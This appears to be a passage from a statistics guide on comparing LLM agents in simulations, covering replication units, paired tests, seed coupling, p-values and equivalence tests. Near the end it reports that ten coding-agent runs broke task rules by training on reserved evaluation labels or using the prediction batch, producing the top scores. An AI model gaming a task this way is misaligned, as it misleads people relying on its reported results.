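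Zheng and colleagues had eight runs with conversation and five without in each scenario, and they counted each run's average drift as one observation. In the community grants scenario, the average drift was 1.68 with conversation and 0.76 without, a gap of 0.917. In the workforce retraining scenario, the gap was 0.912. Each gap is about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. Exact permutation tests gave p = 0.0008 and p = 0.0039, respectively. In the community grants scenario, every run with conversation drifted more than every run without, which gives the lowest p-value possible with this many runs.

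An earlier version of Zheng and colleagues' analysis counted each agent as an observation and gave p below 0.0000001 for the first scenario. Welch's test on the 13 run averages gives p of about 0.001. They conclude that an interacting population is one replicate, however many agents it contains.

That is a good rule, but the drift is not evidence for it. If conversation moved every agent by the same amount in every run, the average drift would rise without making agents in one run any more alike than agents in different runs. The intraclass correlation measures that likeness directly, and it was close to zero in the two conditions with conversation (−0.08 and 0.03). The highest value, 0.13, came from a condition where the agents never talked.

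Coss (2009), in *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses*, argues that researchers should test whether related measurements are independent instead of assuming they aren't. On this view, the low correlations might justify counting agents rather than runs. But five to eight runs give only a rough estimate and could easily miss a true correlation of 0.1, which would produce a design effect of about 11 in a simulation with 100 agents per run. Hurlbert also objects to pooling units when a test finds no significant difference between them, since a small experiment will often fail to detect a real difference. Counting runs is therefore safer unless there are enough of them to show that the correlation is negligible.

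The evidence that conversation causes the drift is also limited. In a control condition with five runs per scenario, each agent wrote private reflections instead of talking, using the same number of model calls. The reflections alone produced about three quarters of the shift, and the difference between talking and writing was not significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Much of the drift may therefore come from a long history of generated text rather than from other agents. Zheng and colleagues also did not preregister the questionnaire as their main outcome (publicly commit to it before seeing the results). Two other measures, of conformity and of consistent wording, showed an effect of conversation in only one scenario.

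The size of the effect also varies by model. In further tests with eight and five runs, conversation increased DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's drift by 1.65 and 1.29, but GPT-4.1-mini's by only 0.11 and 0.003.

### Shared memory, caches and servers

Separate runs can share a history even if their agents never exchange messages. If an agent saves notes and reads them in its next run, a bad note from the first run can lower all the later scores. If the software caches answers and reuses them for identical requests, two runs may contain copies of one answer. Researchers can prevent both problems by clearing the notes and the cache before each run.

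Servers are harder to control. If all of one agent's runs happen on Monday and all of the other's on Tuesday, after an update, the comparison is like Hurlbert's divided field. Any effect of the update looks like a difference between the agents, and more runs on each day make that difference more statistically significant. Something similar may have affected one of the smaller comparisons by Zheng and colleagues. Their DeepSeek runs with and without conversation used different model identifiers, and they have no record of the exact versions.

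Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, compared two ways of training a small agent to use office software, and repeated one training run on a different type of chip. The agent's success rate, averaged over the course of training, was 0.902 on the new chip and 0.852 on the old one. The two training methods differed by only 0.003 on the same measure. One repeat isn't enough to establish that the chip caused the difference, but the result is a good reason not to run each arm on its own hardware.

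*ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, runs both arms on the same machine for each random seed and rotates the machines from seed to seed. A slow or faulty machine then affects both arms, so its effect largely cancels out of the comparison. Hurlbert recommends a similar arrangement for field experiments, with both treatments in every small block of land.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

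Tasks can be matched in the same way as machines. If two agents attempt the same n tasks and their scores on a task are a and b, the variance of the gap between their averages is

[Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)] / n

The covariance is positive when both agents tend to do well on the same tasks, and this makes the gap more precise. Miller points out that only shared difficulty contributes to it, because the chance deviations in separate runs are unrelated. If both agents have the same spread and their scores have a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. (Miller's own example with this correlation gives a reduction of one third, which is an arithmetic slip.)

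A paired t-test uses the difference on each task as its data. It divides the average difference by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences, and has n − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose agents E and F attempt the same five scenarios (invented scores):

| Scenario | Agent E | Agent F | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 | 45 | 3 |
| 3 | 71 | 66 | 5 |
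| 4 | 55 | 53 | 2 |
| 5 | 39 | 33 | 6 |

The differences average 4 points with a standard deviation of 1.58, so the standard error is 0.71, t = 5.66 and p = 0.005. Welch's test on the same ten scores gives a standard error of 7.9 and p = 0.63, because it treats the score gap between the easy third scenario and the hard fifth one as noise, even though both agents faced both scenarios.

Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom. Five pairs leave four, while an unpaired test with equal spreads has eight. This raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.31 to 2.78, so with five pairs the interval only becomes narrower if the correlation exceeds about 0.3. With dozens of tasks, the increase in the multiplier is negligible.

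Trials of the same task can have strongly correlated outcomes because some tasks are harder than others. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, ran two agents three times on each of 80 simulated worlds. An agent's later attempts at a world succeeded 70% of the time when its first attempt had succeeded and 6% of the time when its first attempt had failed, a correlation of about 0.6 between attempts by the same agent. Results from two different agents will usually be less correlated, because a world that is hard for one may not be hard for the other. Pairing two agents' trials by world would therefore help less than this figure suggests.

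When each task ends in a pass or a fail, McNemar's test serves the same purpose. It is the coin-toss comparison that Kübler and colleagues applied to compressed models, and it counts only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, used McNemar's test to compare a team of four models, which propose answers and vote on them, with each model alone. On IFEval, a set of 541 instruction-following tasks, the team scored 88.0% and Grok 4 scored 84.7% (p = 0.044). These figures imply that the team passed about 45 tasks that Grok 4 failed, and failed about 27 that Grok 4 passed. An unpaired test of the same two percentages would give p of about 0.11. The paired result is still weak evidence that the team is better than Grok 4, since it is one of 12 comparisons and a Bonferroni correction would require p below 0.004. GPT-5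 alone scored 87.4%, which was not significantly different from the team's score (p = 0.80).

### Giving both agents the same luck

Simulators can match trials in ways that are rarely possible elsewhere. In a vending-machine simulation, both agents can face the same customers, late deliveries and refund requests. Simulation researchers have used this technique, called common random numbers, since at least the 1950s. They start the simulator from the same random seed for both agents, repeat this with many seeds, and analyze the differences with a paired test.

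Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, paired runs by seed to study a universal basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. A learning algorithm sets the tax policies, and the seed controls both the learning and the economy. Sharma ran 22 seeds with the basic income and the same 22 without it. In the version that rewarded both output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the reduction was 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same 44 runs as unpaired gave an interval from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018. Without pairing, an interval as narrow as the paired one would take roughly 20 times as many runs.

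LLM agents will seldom benefit this much, because the seed usually controls only the simulated world. Sakib tested an agent in simulated office software that failed at random. The schedule of failures explained 33% to 38% of the variance in success on a given task before training and 44% to 53% afterward, so sharing a schedule would remove about a third to a half of the variance in the difference between two runs of that agent. But Sakib had set the failures to be frequent enough to matter, and the same failure may not affect two different agents equally. If what helps one agent tends to hurt the other, the covariance is negative and pairing makes the comparison less precise.

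The same seed doesn't always produce the same events. If a simulator takes its random numbers from a single sequence and one agent places an extra order, that order uses up a number, and the two agents face different events from then on. Sakib's simulator avoids this by tying each random draw to a particular event, identified by the tool, the record involved and how many times the event has occurred. The second lookup of a given order then gets the same draw in both runs, whenever it happens. The consequences can still differ, because they also depend on what each agent did earlier.

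The agents' own randomness is much harder to match. A sampler can choose a token by adding a separate random number to each token's log probability and taking the token with the highest total. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models the same random numbers, which made both models more likely to choose the same tokens. For two small Llama models answering multiple-choice questions on computer science, this reduced the number of samples needed for a given precision by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models but was essentially zero for very different ones.

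The method is therefore worth trying when comparing an original model with a compressed copy, if the researchers control the sampling and both models use the same vocabulary. It helps little when comparing two different agents on long tasks, because even two runs of one agent often diverge early, as Bjarnason and colleagues found. After that, the same random number applies to unrelated choices.

### When a repeated seed is not a new trial

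Matching trials between arms works, but reusing one seed for every run within an arm recreates the problem of the single town. All the runs would share the same lucky or unlucky events, so their average would be weak evidence of how the agent does under other events.

If the agent and the simulator are both deterministic, running one seed ten times produces ten copies of the same result. When Zheng and colleagues asked agents at temperature 0 to divide the budget, the three runs without briefs or conversation gave identical answers. They also repeated the questionnaire at temperature 0 with the saved agents from their main experiment, and rightly did not count these repeats as additional runs.

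More often, the seed fixes the simulated world but the agent's output still varies, as in *ERRAND*. Ten runs on one seed are then like ten runs of one task, so an analyst making a claim about the simulator in general should average them and count the average as one observation.

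## What a p-value means when runs can be generated at will

Even when every run is a new trial, the p-value depends on how many runs the researchers choose to make. An ecologist surveying ponds soon runs out of ponds or money, but a modeler can generate another 10,000 results over a weekend. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014) argue that modelers should stop using statistical significance tests to compare versions of a simulation.

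Their first reason is that enough runs will make any real difference significant, however small, so modelers can get the p-value they want by choosing the number of runs. Their second is that the null hypothesis is false from the start, because the modelers programmed the versions differently, so a test that finds no difference only means there were too few runs.

### A small effect in 24,000 simulations

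Their main example is a model of rocky reefs with lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed. Marzloff and colleagues tested how much the model's results depend on the functional response, the formula for how much a lobster eats as its prey become more plentiful. They ran the model 8,000 times with each of three standard formulas and compared the resulting reefs using an analysis of variance, which extends the t-test to more than two groups. Its statistic, F, is usually around 1 when all groups have the same true mean. Here F was 67.5 and p was below 10⁻¹⁵. Marzloff and colleagues attributed this to the huge number of runs, compared the results by eye, and concluded that the formula had little effect.

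The F value supports their conclusion. An F of 67.5 with three groups and 24,000 runs means that the choice of formula explains 2 × 67.5 / (2 × 67.5 + 23,997) = 0.56% of the variance. With 20 runs per formula, an effect of this size would typically give an F of about 1.2, below the 3.2 needed for significance. White and colleagues agree that the p-value was meaningless, but they would have measured the difference and compared it with a threshold for ecological importance chosen beforehand.

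The arithmetic is simplest for two arms. If each has n runs and the same standard deviation, and their averages differ by d standard deviations, then t = d√(n/2). With d fixed at 0.1:

| Runs per arm | t | p | 95% interval for the difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.54 to 0.74 |
| 400 | 1.4 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.025 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 0.0000000000015 | 0.07 to 0.13 |

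The observed difference is the same in every row. It reaches p = 0.05 at 769 runs per arm and p = 0.001 at about 2,170. At 20 runs per arm it is not significant, so a modeler who wants to report that two versions agree can stop there.

Troitzsch (2014), in *Simulation Experiments and Significance Tests*, also argues that the interesting result of a simulation is the size of an effect, not its existence. Secchi and Seri, who found most of the simulation experiments they reviewed underpowered, want modelers to keep testing. They add that once the planned experiment is finished, modelers can do far more runs than the test needs and check which differences become significant, since an unexpected one may reveal a fault in the model.

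### Where White and colleagues accept statistics

White and colleagues do not object to using analysis of variance to estimate the size of effects and how much of the variation comes from each factor. They cite Corell and colleagues, who simulated larvae drifting in the Baltic Sea under 216 combinations of conditions, such as spawning season and depth, with three runs of each. Corell and colleagues used the analysis to see which conditions most affected how far the larvae traveled. Splitting the variance of an agent's score into a task part and a run part is the same kind of analysis.

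They also accept simulations that imitate a study to check its methods, as Colas and colleagues did in measuring the false alarm rate of Welch's test. They accept comparing simulated results with real observations, but warn that the standard tests can mislead there too.

Testing can also help when researchers try to reproduce someone else's simulation. Radax and Rengs (2009), in *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, rebuilt a model by Joshua Epstein from its written description. In this model, agents on a 30 × 30 grid either cooperate with their neighbors or exploit them, gain or lose resources as a result, and reproduce or die. Radax and Rengs identified seven details that were unclear or worth checking, such as whether a dead agent disappears at once or at the end of the round. Two options for each detail gave them 128 candidate versions.

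They ran each version 30 times under two of Epstein's settings and used t-tests to compare the numbers of cooperators and defectors with the published ones. Under one setting, the tests rejected 127 versions, and the only one left updated all agents simultaneously, which Epstein had explicitly ruled out. Under the other, they rejected 121. No version passed under both settings, so the published description probably leaves something out. The null hypothesis could plausibly have been true in these tests, because a correct reconstruction would have the same true means as the original.

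Radax and Rengs also found a case where two different programs have exactly the same true mean. One of the seven details was whether newborn agents start at age one or at a random age. When there is no maximum age, an agent's age has no effect. In that setting, 3 of the 64 pairs of versions that differed only in this detail had significantly different results, about what a 5% false alarm rate would produce. With a maximum age, 54 pairs did.

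The surviving versions may still differ from Epstein's. The version that survived under the first setting averaged 785 cooperators, compared with his 779, and the reported standard deviations give a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to 14. More runs of the new version could reduce the standard error of the difference from 4.0 to no lower than 2.7, because Epstein's average comes from 30 runs. In the journal version of this work, *Prospects and Pitfalls of Statistical Testing*, Radax and Rengs (2010) conclude that the power of such comparisons depends largely on the available data.

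### How the argument applies to LLM agents

Few researchers have enough compute to make a trivial difference between LLM agents statistically significant. At the median spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.15 percentage points, or less than one task in 500. Reaching p = 0.025 for that difference would take 1,000 runs per arm, or 88,000 GPU hours in total at 44 GPU hours per run. An observed gap of 0.03 standard deviations is significant with 8,000 runs per arm, but with five runs per arm the gap has to be about 1.46 standard deviations. A significant result from five runs per arm therefore reflects a large observed gap rather than an enormous sample, though the true gap may be much smaller.

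White and colleagues also assume that the programmer knows whether the null hypothesis is true. Someone comparing two LLM agents knows that the models or scaffolds differ, but usually doesn't know which agent will score higher, and wouldn't know even with all of a model's weights. Without a significance test, a laboratory would nearly always find a winner, even between two equally good agents.

It therefore matters whether a test is meant to show that two agents differ at all or which one is better. Two different models almost certainly have different true means, so rejecting exact equality tells us little. (An exception is a new scaffold feature that is never used on the tasks tested, like age in Epstein's model.) The direction of the difference is worth testing, and an ordinary t-test can do it. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level has a 2.5% false alarm rate in each direction. If the agents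 differ and the test's assumptions hold, it will declare the worse agent better in at most 2.5% of experiments, however small the difference and however many runs there are.

Suppose the true difference between two agents is 0.1 standard deviations. With 20 runs per arm, the better agent comes out significantly ahead in about 5% of experiments and the worse one in about 1%. With 1,000 runs per arm, the better agent comes out significantly ahead in 61% of experiments and the worse one almost never does. The additional runs provide information about which agent is ahead, but they don't make its lead larger.

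A p-value doesn't measure how much better one agent is than another. A p-value of 0.001 from 2,000 runs may reflect a much smaller difference than a p-value of 0.04 from five runs. Researchers should therefore report the number of runs, the reason for choosing it and the run-to-run standard deviation alongside the p-value.

### When model responses are cheap

Cost is much less of a constraint when each trial is a single short answer. In a simulated survey, a language model answers questions as many different consumers. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) asked models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families to play shoppers, such as a 59-year-old professor with a high income. Each simulated shopper read a customer's statement about wanting to buy sneakers and said whether they would be interested too.

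To measure false alarms, Helm and Priebe split 50 wordings of this statement into two halves and compared the halves as if they described different products. At the 5% threshold, two standard paired tests gave a significant preference more than 80% of the time in some configurations. The false alarm rate rose with more shoppers, more wordings or more repeated answers.

The tests counted each shopper as an independent observation, but all the shoppers read the same wordings. A phrase that makes one shopper more likely to say yes tends to do the same to the others. The two sets of sentences therefore get slightly different answers, and enough responses will make that difference significant, even though the product is the same. This is the false null hypothesis that White and colleagues describe, and here an irrelevant difference in phrasing makes it false. The experiment is evidence for this,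 but the paper's formal proof doesn't work as written, because its equations give both messages identical wording effects, which cancel out.

Helm and Priebe propose averaging the difference within each pair of wordings over all the shoppers and treating that average as one observation. A permutation test then randomly reverses the signs of these averages. The test's false alarm rate stayed close to 5% with 50 shoppers. The number of observations now grows only with the number of wordings, not with the number of shoppers or repeated answers. The exact version needs at least six pairs of wordings to reach significance at the 5% level, since with five the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06.

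In the comparison of sneakers with boots, the direction of the preference also varied between models, sometimes within the same family. Switching models may therefore reverse a significant result, however many answers the first model gave.

Simulated answers also often vary less than people's answers, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025). This lowers p-values, because halving the spread doubles the t for the same average difference. The paper also recommends preregistering the analysis, since data are so easy to generate that it is tempting to try many comparisons and report only the significant ones.

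### What extra runs cannot add

Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig (2018), in *Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples*, accept that p-values shrink as runs accumulate, but think critics who stop there miss the main problem. They imagine a barber deciding whether to hire a second. He tries out an applicant for one day, builds a simulation from that day's service times and runs it 1,000 times. He compares the results with his past records and finds, with p = 0.001, that the larger shop would serve enough customers to be profitable. But the trial day may have been unusual, and all 1,000 runs repeat whatever was unusual about it.

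Replacing the p-value with an effect size or a confidence interval wouldn't help the barber. The estimated increase in customers would still come from that one day, and the interval around it would become far too narrow.

In a small experiment, Hofmann and colleagues drew two samples of 50 from the same normal distribution and fitted a model to each. With 50 new draws from each model, a test found no significant difference, but with 500 it found one. The averages of two samples of 50 typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations by chance. In a t-test, that gap would give a t of 1.0 with 50 new draws per model and 3.2 with 500. The larger test correctly detects that the fitted models differ, but it does not show that both were fitted to samples from the same distribution.

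They do approve of huge samples for testing random number generators, where researchers may use 100 million numbers and treat even p = 0.0001 as inconclusive. Those tests concern the program itself, as does the question of which of two LLM agents scores higher in a particular simulator. Nobody specified the distribution of the agents' scores in advance, and each new run is an actual observation of what an agent does. The barber's problem arises with the simulated customers and suppliers, whose behavior someone had to assume or leave to another model. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) similarly points out that generating more simulated survey answers reduces the random noise but not the mismatch with real people.

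### Testing against an invented baseline

The problem is most serious when the researchers invent one entire arm, as Drammeh did with the manual times in the incident-response study. In Welch's formula, that arm contributes s₂²/n₂ to the squared standard error. The researchers choose n₂, and as they increase it, this term approaches zero and the average of the draws approaches the mean they assumed, μ. The formula becomes

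t = (x̄₁ − μ) / (s₁/√n₁)

This is a test of the measured arm against a fixed number.

Suppose an agent resolves an average of 53 support tickets a day over 20 simulated days, with a standard deviation of 5 (invented numbers). The researchers have no data on human staff, so they assume an average of 50 with the same standard deviation. If they draw 20 staff days and the draws match the assumption, t is 1.90 and p is 0.065. With a million draws, t is 2.68 and p is 0.015. The result is now significant, but the researchers have learned nothing more about the staff. If real staff average 52, the correct comparison, against 52, gives p = 0.38.

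If researchers invent the data for both arms, they decide which arm does better when they set the two means. A significant result then shows only that the program drew enough numbers to detect the difference they set.

A report is more informative if it leaves out the draws and gives the agent's own 95% interval, here 50.7 to 55.3 tickets, and the source of the staff estimate. Readers can then see that the agent's lead is significant only if the staff average is below 50.7, and judge whether the estimate of 50 is reliable enough to support that conclusion.

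## Whether a detected difference is large enough to matter

Agent A's lead over agent B can be statistically significant and still be too small to justify switching to A. Papers report the size of a lead as a raw difference, a standardized difference, or the chance that one run of A beats one run of B.

### Raw difference, Cohen's d and the chance of winning

The raw difference is the gap between the two means in the original units, here 55 − 48 = 7 tasks. The usual standardized difference, Cohen's d, divides this gap by the pooled standard deviation, s:

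d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s

For A and B, d is 7/4.74 = 1.48, so the means are about one and a half run-to-run standard deviations apart. Readers can calculate d from a published t-test as t√(2/n). Because d tends to be too large in small samples, Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends a corrected version, Hedges' g, which multiplies d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of runs. Hedges' g for A and B is 1.33.

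The chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B is called the probability of superiority. If scores are normal, the gap between two such runs is also normal, with variance s₁² + s₂², so

P(A beats B) = Φ((x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(z) is the share of the normal distribution below z. For A and B, this is Φ(7/√45) = Φ(1.04), or 85%. When both agents have the same spread, the formula reduces to Φ(d/√2), the conversion given in effectsize's *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes* (2026). A d of 0.2 corresponds to 56%, 0.5 to 64%, 0.8 to 71% and 2 to 92%. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, gives a familiar case of the last figure: a randomly chosen young man is taller than a randomly chosen young woman about 92% of the time.

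Ruscio and Gera (2013) discuss a way to estimate the probability that a run of agent A outscores a run of agent B without assuming normal scores. It counts the pairs of runs in which A scores higher. If B's five scores were each 7 below a different one of A's five, A would win 22 of the 25 possible pairs, or 88%. Converting d to this probability by assuming normal scores can fail badly when the scores are skewed. If agent C usually beats agent D but their true means are equal, the true d is zero and the conversion gives 50%.

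### Why a large d does not show practical importance

Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens considers these labels arbitrary and points out that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter even with a d of 0.1. Conde and colleagues still recommend d as a sign of whether a change to an agent is "practically meaningful". But d only measures a gain relative to the noise around it, and the designer of a simulation can often reduce that noise, which raises d even if the gain stays the same.

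Suppose a new version of a vending-machine agent earns $20 more per simulated year than the old one (invented numbers). One simulator gives every run the same customers and deliveries, and the other draws them at random:

| Simulator | Raw gain | Standard deviation | d | Chance that the new version wins | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed customers | $20 | $5 | 4 | 99.8% | 3 |
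| Random customers | $20 | $400 | 0.05 | 51% | about 6,300 |

In both cases, the owner of one machine gains an average of $20 a year, which wouldn't cover a $50 license fee, while a company with 10,000 machines gains $200,000. The d of 4 shows only that the gain is easy to detect in the first simulator, which helps in planning the number of runs but not in deciding whether to buy the new version. The chance of winning has the same limitation. It helps someone who will use the agent once, but only if the simulated spread resembles the spread that person will face.

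In *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) compared two rules for combining a simulated robot's laser readings into a map, using 15 paired runs. One rule labeled 99.25% of the map's cells correctly and the other 99.12%. The gap of 0.13 percentage points hardly varied between runs, so d was 13.5. They judged the gap negligible and warn that d grows "without limit" as a simulation becomes more deterministic. The same rule had less error in its predicted probabilities in all 15 runs, with a d of 14.9. When they matched the two rules' settings by a different criterion, the other rule had less error in all 15, so even a very large d can depend on one design choice.

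*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, reports an even larger d, above 30, from three runs per condition. It warns readers not to interpret this as a conventional effect size because the runs differed only through server noise.

The value of d also depends on which standard deviation is used. Agents E and F differed by an average of 4 points on five matched scenarios. Dividing by the standard deviation of their scores, 12.5, gives a d of 0.32. Dividing by the standard deviation of the five differences, 1.58, gives 2.53, which papers also call Cohen's d.

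Standardizing can reverse a comparison. *Standardized or simple effect size* (Baguley, 2009) cites an experiment on how much people slow down when responding to a sound they had just ignored. Older adults slowed by 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53, but the standardized difference, d, was smaller for older adults (0.58 versus 0.83) because their responses varied more. Baguley recommends reporting the raw difference with a confidence interval in most cases, and that is also the better default for agents. Standardized differences are mainly useful for combining studies that measured similar effects in different units.

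### Setting the smallest difference worth having

Before starting the runs, researchers can decide how large a difference would change what they do. Suppose agent A costs $30 more than agent B per 100 tasks, and each additional task solved saves $10 of staff time. A has to solve 3 more tasks per 100 than B to cover its extra cost, so the threshold is 3 tasks. If the researchers set the threshold after seeing the results, they could easily pick one that favors the agent they prefer.

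The threshold can also be set in units of time or harm. For an agent that drafts reports, it might be a minimum number of minutes of editing saved. For one that can delete files or issue refunds, a company might require at least 3 more solved tasks per hundred and no more than one additional harmful error per 1,000 runs. Checking the limit on harm can take far more runs. Even if an agent makes no harmful errors, it takes about 3,000 independent runs to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

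When the outcome has no price, researchers can ask the people affected. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients rate their back pain on a 100-millimeter scale. The smallest change that counts as important is 9 millimeters, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better". In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) suggest asking what result would change clinical practice or lead someone to develop a compound into a drug.

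If no practical threshold exists, *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to examine. This makes the study's limits clear, but it doesn't work well for small agent experiments. With five runs per arm, the paper's planning formula gives a threshold of about 1.9 standard deviations, or almost 9 tasks for A and B. Five runs can rule out a difference that large, but a company may care about a much smaller one.

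### Reading the result against the threshold

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out differences large enough to matter. The most common version, two one-sided tests (TOST), uses the same standard error (SE) as Welch's test. With a threshold of Δ in either direction, it calculates

t₁ = (x̄₁ − x̄₂ + Δ) / SE and t₂ = (x̄₁ − x̄₂ − Δ) / SE

A large positive t₁ is evidence against A being worse by Δ or more, and a large negative t₂ is evidence against A being better by Δ or more. If both one-sided p-values are below 0.05, the analyst concludes that the agents are equivalent within Δ. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The confidence level is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

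Lakens distinguishes four outcomes when researchers run both an ordinary test and an equivalence test. With Δ = 3 tasks and invented results from large samples, they look like this:

| A's observed lead | 90% interval | 95% interval | Differs from zero? | Equivalent within 3 tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | −1.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
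| 7 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 4.1 to 9.9 | Yes | No |
| 2 | −2.9 to 6.9 | −3.9 to 7.9 | No | No |

The lead of 1.5 tasks in this table is real but too small to justify switching. This outcome becomes common when runs are cheap. The bottom row is inconclusive, and only more data can settle it.

A difference can be significant and fail the equivalence test but still be too small to matter. In the original five-run comparison, A leads by 7 tasks with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 13.9. The lead is significant, and the equivalence test does not show that the agents are within 3 tasks of each other, but the true lead could still be 1 or 2. To show that the lead is large enough to justify switching, the whole interval has to lie above 3. A one-sided test against 3 instead of 0 gives t = (7 − 3)/3 = 1.33 and p = 0.11. If the true lead is 7, showing that it exceeds 3 with 80% power takes about 23 runs per arm, compared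 with 8 for showing that it exceeds zero.

Showing that two agents are equivalent also takes many runs. If they are truly equal, 80% power requires about 17.1 × (σ/Δ)² runs per agent, where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the threshold. For A and B, with a threshold of 3 tasks, that is 43 runs per agent.

Researchers who want to replace an expensive agent with a cheaper one usually need only a non-inferiority test, which checks that the new agent isn't worse by Δ or more. An equivalence test is the wrong choice there because a much better agent would fail it. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a model can replace human annotators. In its simulations, models better than the humans passed the non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time and the equivalence test 3.0% of the time. The equivalence test also needed more data. Models equal to the humans passed it 7% of the time with 100 items and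 52% with 300.

The choice of threshold can decide the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a small model with GPT-4o mini on listeners' five-point ratings. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229 points, inside the preset threshold of 0.25. The same data would have been inconclusive with a threshold of 0.2.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report on their own computation, reports the narrowest equivalence threshold that its data, from more than 11,000 paired trials, could pass, instead of choosing a threshold itself. Readers can compare that figure with their own requirements, but it doesn't establish equivalence by itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes this distinction for its own results, calling such figures "exclusion bounds" and treating the widest as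 inconclusive.

### How 584 runs of one task compare agents

*Identical Runs, Different Results* compares detectable differences with useful ones on a single machine-learning task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. They scored each resulting program on one million flights from 2006 that no agent had seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

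The study began with 116 runs that combined six scaffolds with several models, mostly three runs per combination. For four of the six models in the main comparison, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds' averages was about as large as the gap between runs of a single agent. The study then ran six agents, made from three scaffolds and two models, 52 times each, and later ran the same three scaffolds 52 times each with a larger model, GLM-5.3, bringing the total to 584 runs.

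Across 312 runs, the six agents' averages spanned 0.0095, while a typical agent's run-to-run standard deviation was 0.0107. These figures exclude runs that broke the task's rules. With GLM-5.3, the largest gap between two scaffolds was 0.0067, which would take about 39 runs per arm to detect with 80% power. With the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, the largest gap was 0.0039, which would take about 113 runs per arm. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked these gaps after seeing the results, so the true gaps may be smaller and take more runs to detect.

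Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 had a clearer effect. It raised the average score by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors. But if a team ran each model once, the smaller model would score higher 28% of the time, because the gain is only 0.87 run-to-run standard deviations. The normal formula gives the larger model a Φ(0.87/√2) = 73% chance of scoring higher, close to the 72% observed. The gain is many standard errors from zero because each average comes from about 150 runs.

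The two groups of runs took place a day apart on a hosted service, so a change in the service could have contributed to the gain. An earlier comparison, in which the runs overlapped in time, found a similar gain of 0.0075, which makes this less likely.

At list prices, a run cost roughly $9 with GLM-5.3 and 60 cents with GLM-5.3 Flash. A reader can't tell from the 7.1 standard errors or the 0.87 standard deviations whether the improvement is worth the higher price.

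AUC doesn't show this either, because it averages over every possible cutoff for flagging a case, while a team uses only one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compare two of the delivered programs, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, for an imagined team with a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, where a false alarm costs $10 and a missed case $100. If the team can review 100,000 cases, the program with the higher AUC catches 252 more positives and saves about $27,700. If it can review only 5,000, the same program catches 41 fewer and costs about $4,500 more. So a threshold for a meaningful difference could favor the wrong program if it is set in AUC.

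### Ranking agents and picking an output

A team that wants one good program can run an agent several times, reject any results that broke the rules, and keep the best of the rest. It therefore doesn't need to know which agent is best on average.

Ten of the 312 runs used data in ways the task didn't allow. Five trained the program on labeled flights reserved for evaluation, and five calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. These ten included the seven highest scores in the study, so a team that picked the highest score would have chosen a run that broke the rules. Removing the ten lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the gaps between the agents' averages. None of them had seen the hidden test flights, and the extra training data may have made some of the programs better at predicting.

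Among runs that followed the rules, keeping the best of three raised the median score by 0.0081 (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. The chance that at least one of three attempts followed the rules was at least 99.88%. The selection used scores on the evaluation flights, which ranked an agent's programs almost exactly as the hidden test did. More attempts mainly protected against an unlucky low score. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of the selected scores by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

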